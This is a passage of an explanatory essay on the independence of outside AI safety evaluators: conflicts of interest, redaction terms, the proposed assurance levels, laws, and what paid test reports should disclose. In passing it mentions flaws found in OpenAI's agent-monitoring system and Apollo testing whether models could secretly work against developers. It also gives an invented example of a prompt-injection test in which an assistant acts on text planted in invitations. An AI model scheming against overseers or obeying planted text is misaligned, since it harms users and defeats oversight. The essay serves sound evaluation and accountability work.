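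One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". That answer was accurate, and METR hadn't hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosure page. The general duty in section 2.4 arguably covers job talks too. He is still right about the checklist, because a less careful evaluator could complete it truthfully and never mention a job offer.

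### How evaluators' terms compare

METR's record shows that an evaluator's independence can vary from job to job. In 2025 it said that it took no funding from AI companies, though it used free computing credits. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on the testing of the gpt-oss models before publication, and METR (2025) disclosed that it had made one material edit and changed no conclusions. The edit removed a comparison with an earlier draft of an OpenAI paper. METR had used the comparison to show how OpenAI responded to one of its recommendations, so readers lost a little evidence about OpenAI's conduct, although METR told them what kind of evidence it was.

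METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Other testers could include the same statement in their reports.

METR accepted weaker terms that summer. It and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes.

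Transluce is a non-profit too, but commercial testers can have more complicated interests. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, began an assessment of OpenAI in November 2026. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks the new arrangement looks much like contract work. These ties don't show that Goodfire's findings will be wrong, but readers should know whether Anthropic has kept its stake.

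### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors should check developers' safety and security claims much as accountants check their finances. It finds that most current assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers give deeper access, it is usually through one-off contracts that the public can't see, and the developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Outsiders often can't tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

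The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about one system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of the company's risks, with more private information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
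| AAL-3 | A company-wide assessment that takes still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Confidence that the company hasn't deceived the auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Even the best current audits therefore can't rule out that a developer misled the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They call for new ways of paying auditors and an oversight body that could revoke auditors' accreditation. Audit conclusions would expire when the system changes enough to undermine them.

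Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. That is a reason to be wary of their estimate of how much auditing the world needs. However, their description of secret contracts matches the terms METR and Redwood accepted that summer.

### Laws and the September 2026 promises

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, evaluators would not be owned or governed by developers, have other significant business with them, or be paid according to their findings. They would also be protected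 from retaliatory lawsuits and keep their funding after an unflattering report. A testing start-up that also sells filters to a developer would probably not meet these conditions.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. They include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Six companies also signed the White House accord in September, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no uniform rules.

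The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Two relevant state measures are Illinois's SB 315, on outside audits, and California's AB 1405, which lawmakers introduced in 2025 to make AI auditors enrol with the state. Bills change a lot before they pass, so a tester should read the official text and its current status before advertising an "independent audit" in either state. She should check who counts as an auditor, whether an auditor may sell the client other services, and how long she must wait before taking a job with that client.

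The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to get "appropriate" access to models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a workshop report on the qualifications and independence these evaluators should have.

### The dispute over OpenAI's assessors

On 16 November OpenAI named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

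Developers have good reasons to restrict outside assessors. An assessor might carry trade secrets to a rival, and an early report could expose a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential and that companies should be able to correct factual errors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) sees outside assessments as a complement to developers' internal ones, for use "where appropriate". Assessments also need money for experts and computing, and Tech Policy Press considers philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field. A ban on company money would leave most testing to the developers.

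Critics reply that OpenAI promised more than this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

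The critics are right that this isn't employee-level access, since an employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. But Apollo's terms are better than the ones METR and Redwood accepted in the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms protect secrets and still let Apollo tell readers that something is missing, so it's hard to see why any evaluator should accept less.

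OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also has sections on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may fill one of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1.

### What a paid report should disclose

A small testing firm can't create a central fund, but it can insist on payment when it delivers the report, whether or not the client likes it. It can also tell readers what they need to judge the work:

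- who paid, how much, and whether any of it depended on the results
- other business, shares, family ties, investors and job talks involving the client or its competitors, over the past four years
- who chose the scope, and what the client excluded or refused to provide
- the dates, hours, product version and number of attempts
- every finding by severity, and who set the ratings
- who reviewed the draft, what they asked to change, and whether any redaction affects the conclusions
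- which fixes the testers checked themselves

A disclosure can be short. Mother Jones ended its critical article about OpenAI with two sentences saying that its parent company is suing OpenAI and that OpenAI denies the allegations.

Suppose the scheduling firm, here called Larkfield, wants to put this on its website after the pilot:

> Independent experts spent four weeks attacking our assistant and found no serious flaws.

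All the details below are invented, but the student might send back something like this:

> Larkfield paid us $90,000 to test version 2.3 of its scheduling assistant on the web. Two testers spent 160 hours attacking it between 21 September and 2 October 2026. We have not worked for Larkfield or its competitors before, own no shares in them and are not discussing jobs there. We have offered to sell Larkfield a retest. We ran 600 trials with text planted in invitations, emails and shared documents. The assistant never showed us another customer's data or sent a message without approval. It cancelled or moved the wrong appointment in 14 trials. We rate that flaw as moderate, but Larkfield rates it as low because users can undo the change. Larkfield excluded its phone app and payment features. We had no access to source code and did not test attacks that build up over several days. Larkfield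 read a draft and asked for three changes. We corrected a factual error, removed the name of an internal server and declined to delete the paragraph about appointments. Larkfield says it has since fixed that flaw. We have not checked the fix, and our results do not cover later versions.

Larkfield's sentence is true if "serious" is read the way Larkfield wants. But the testers spent only two of the four weeks attacking the assistant, and a surgeon whose appointments vanished might consider the flaw serious. The contract should let Larkfield publish the testers' statement in full or link to it, but not replace it with a summary of its own.
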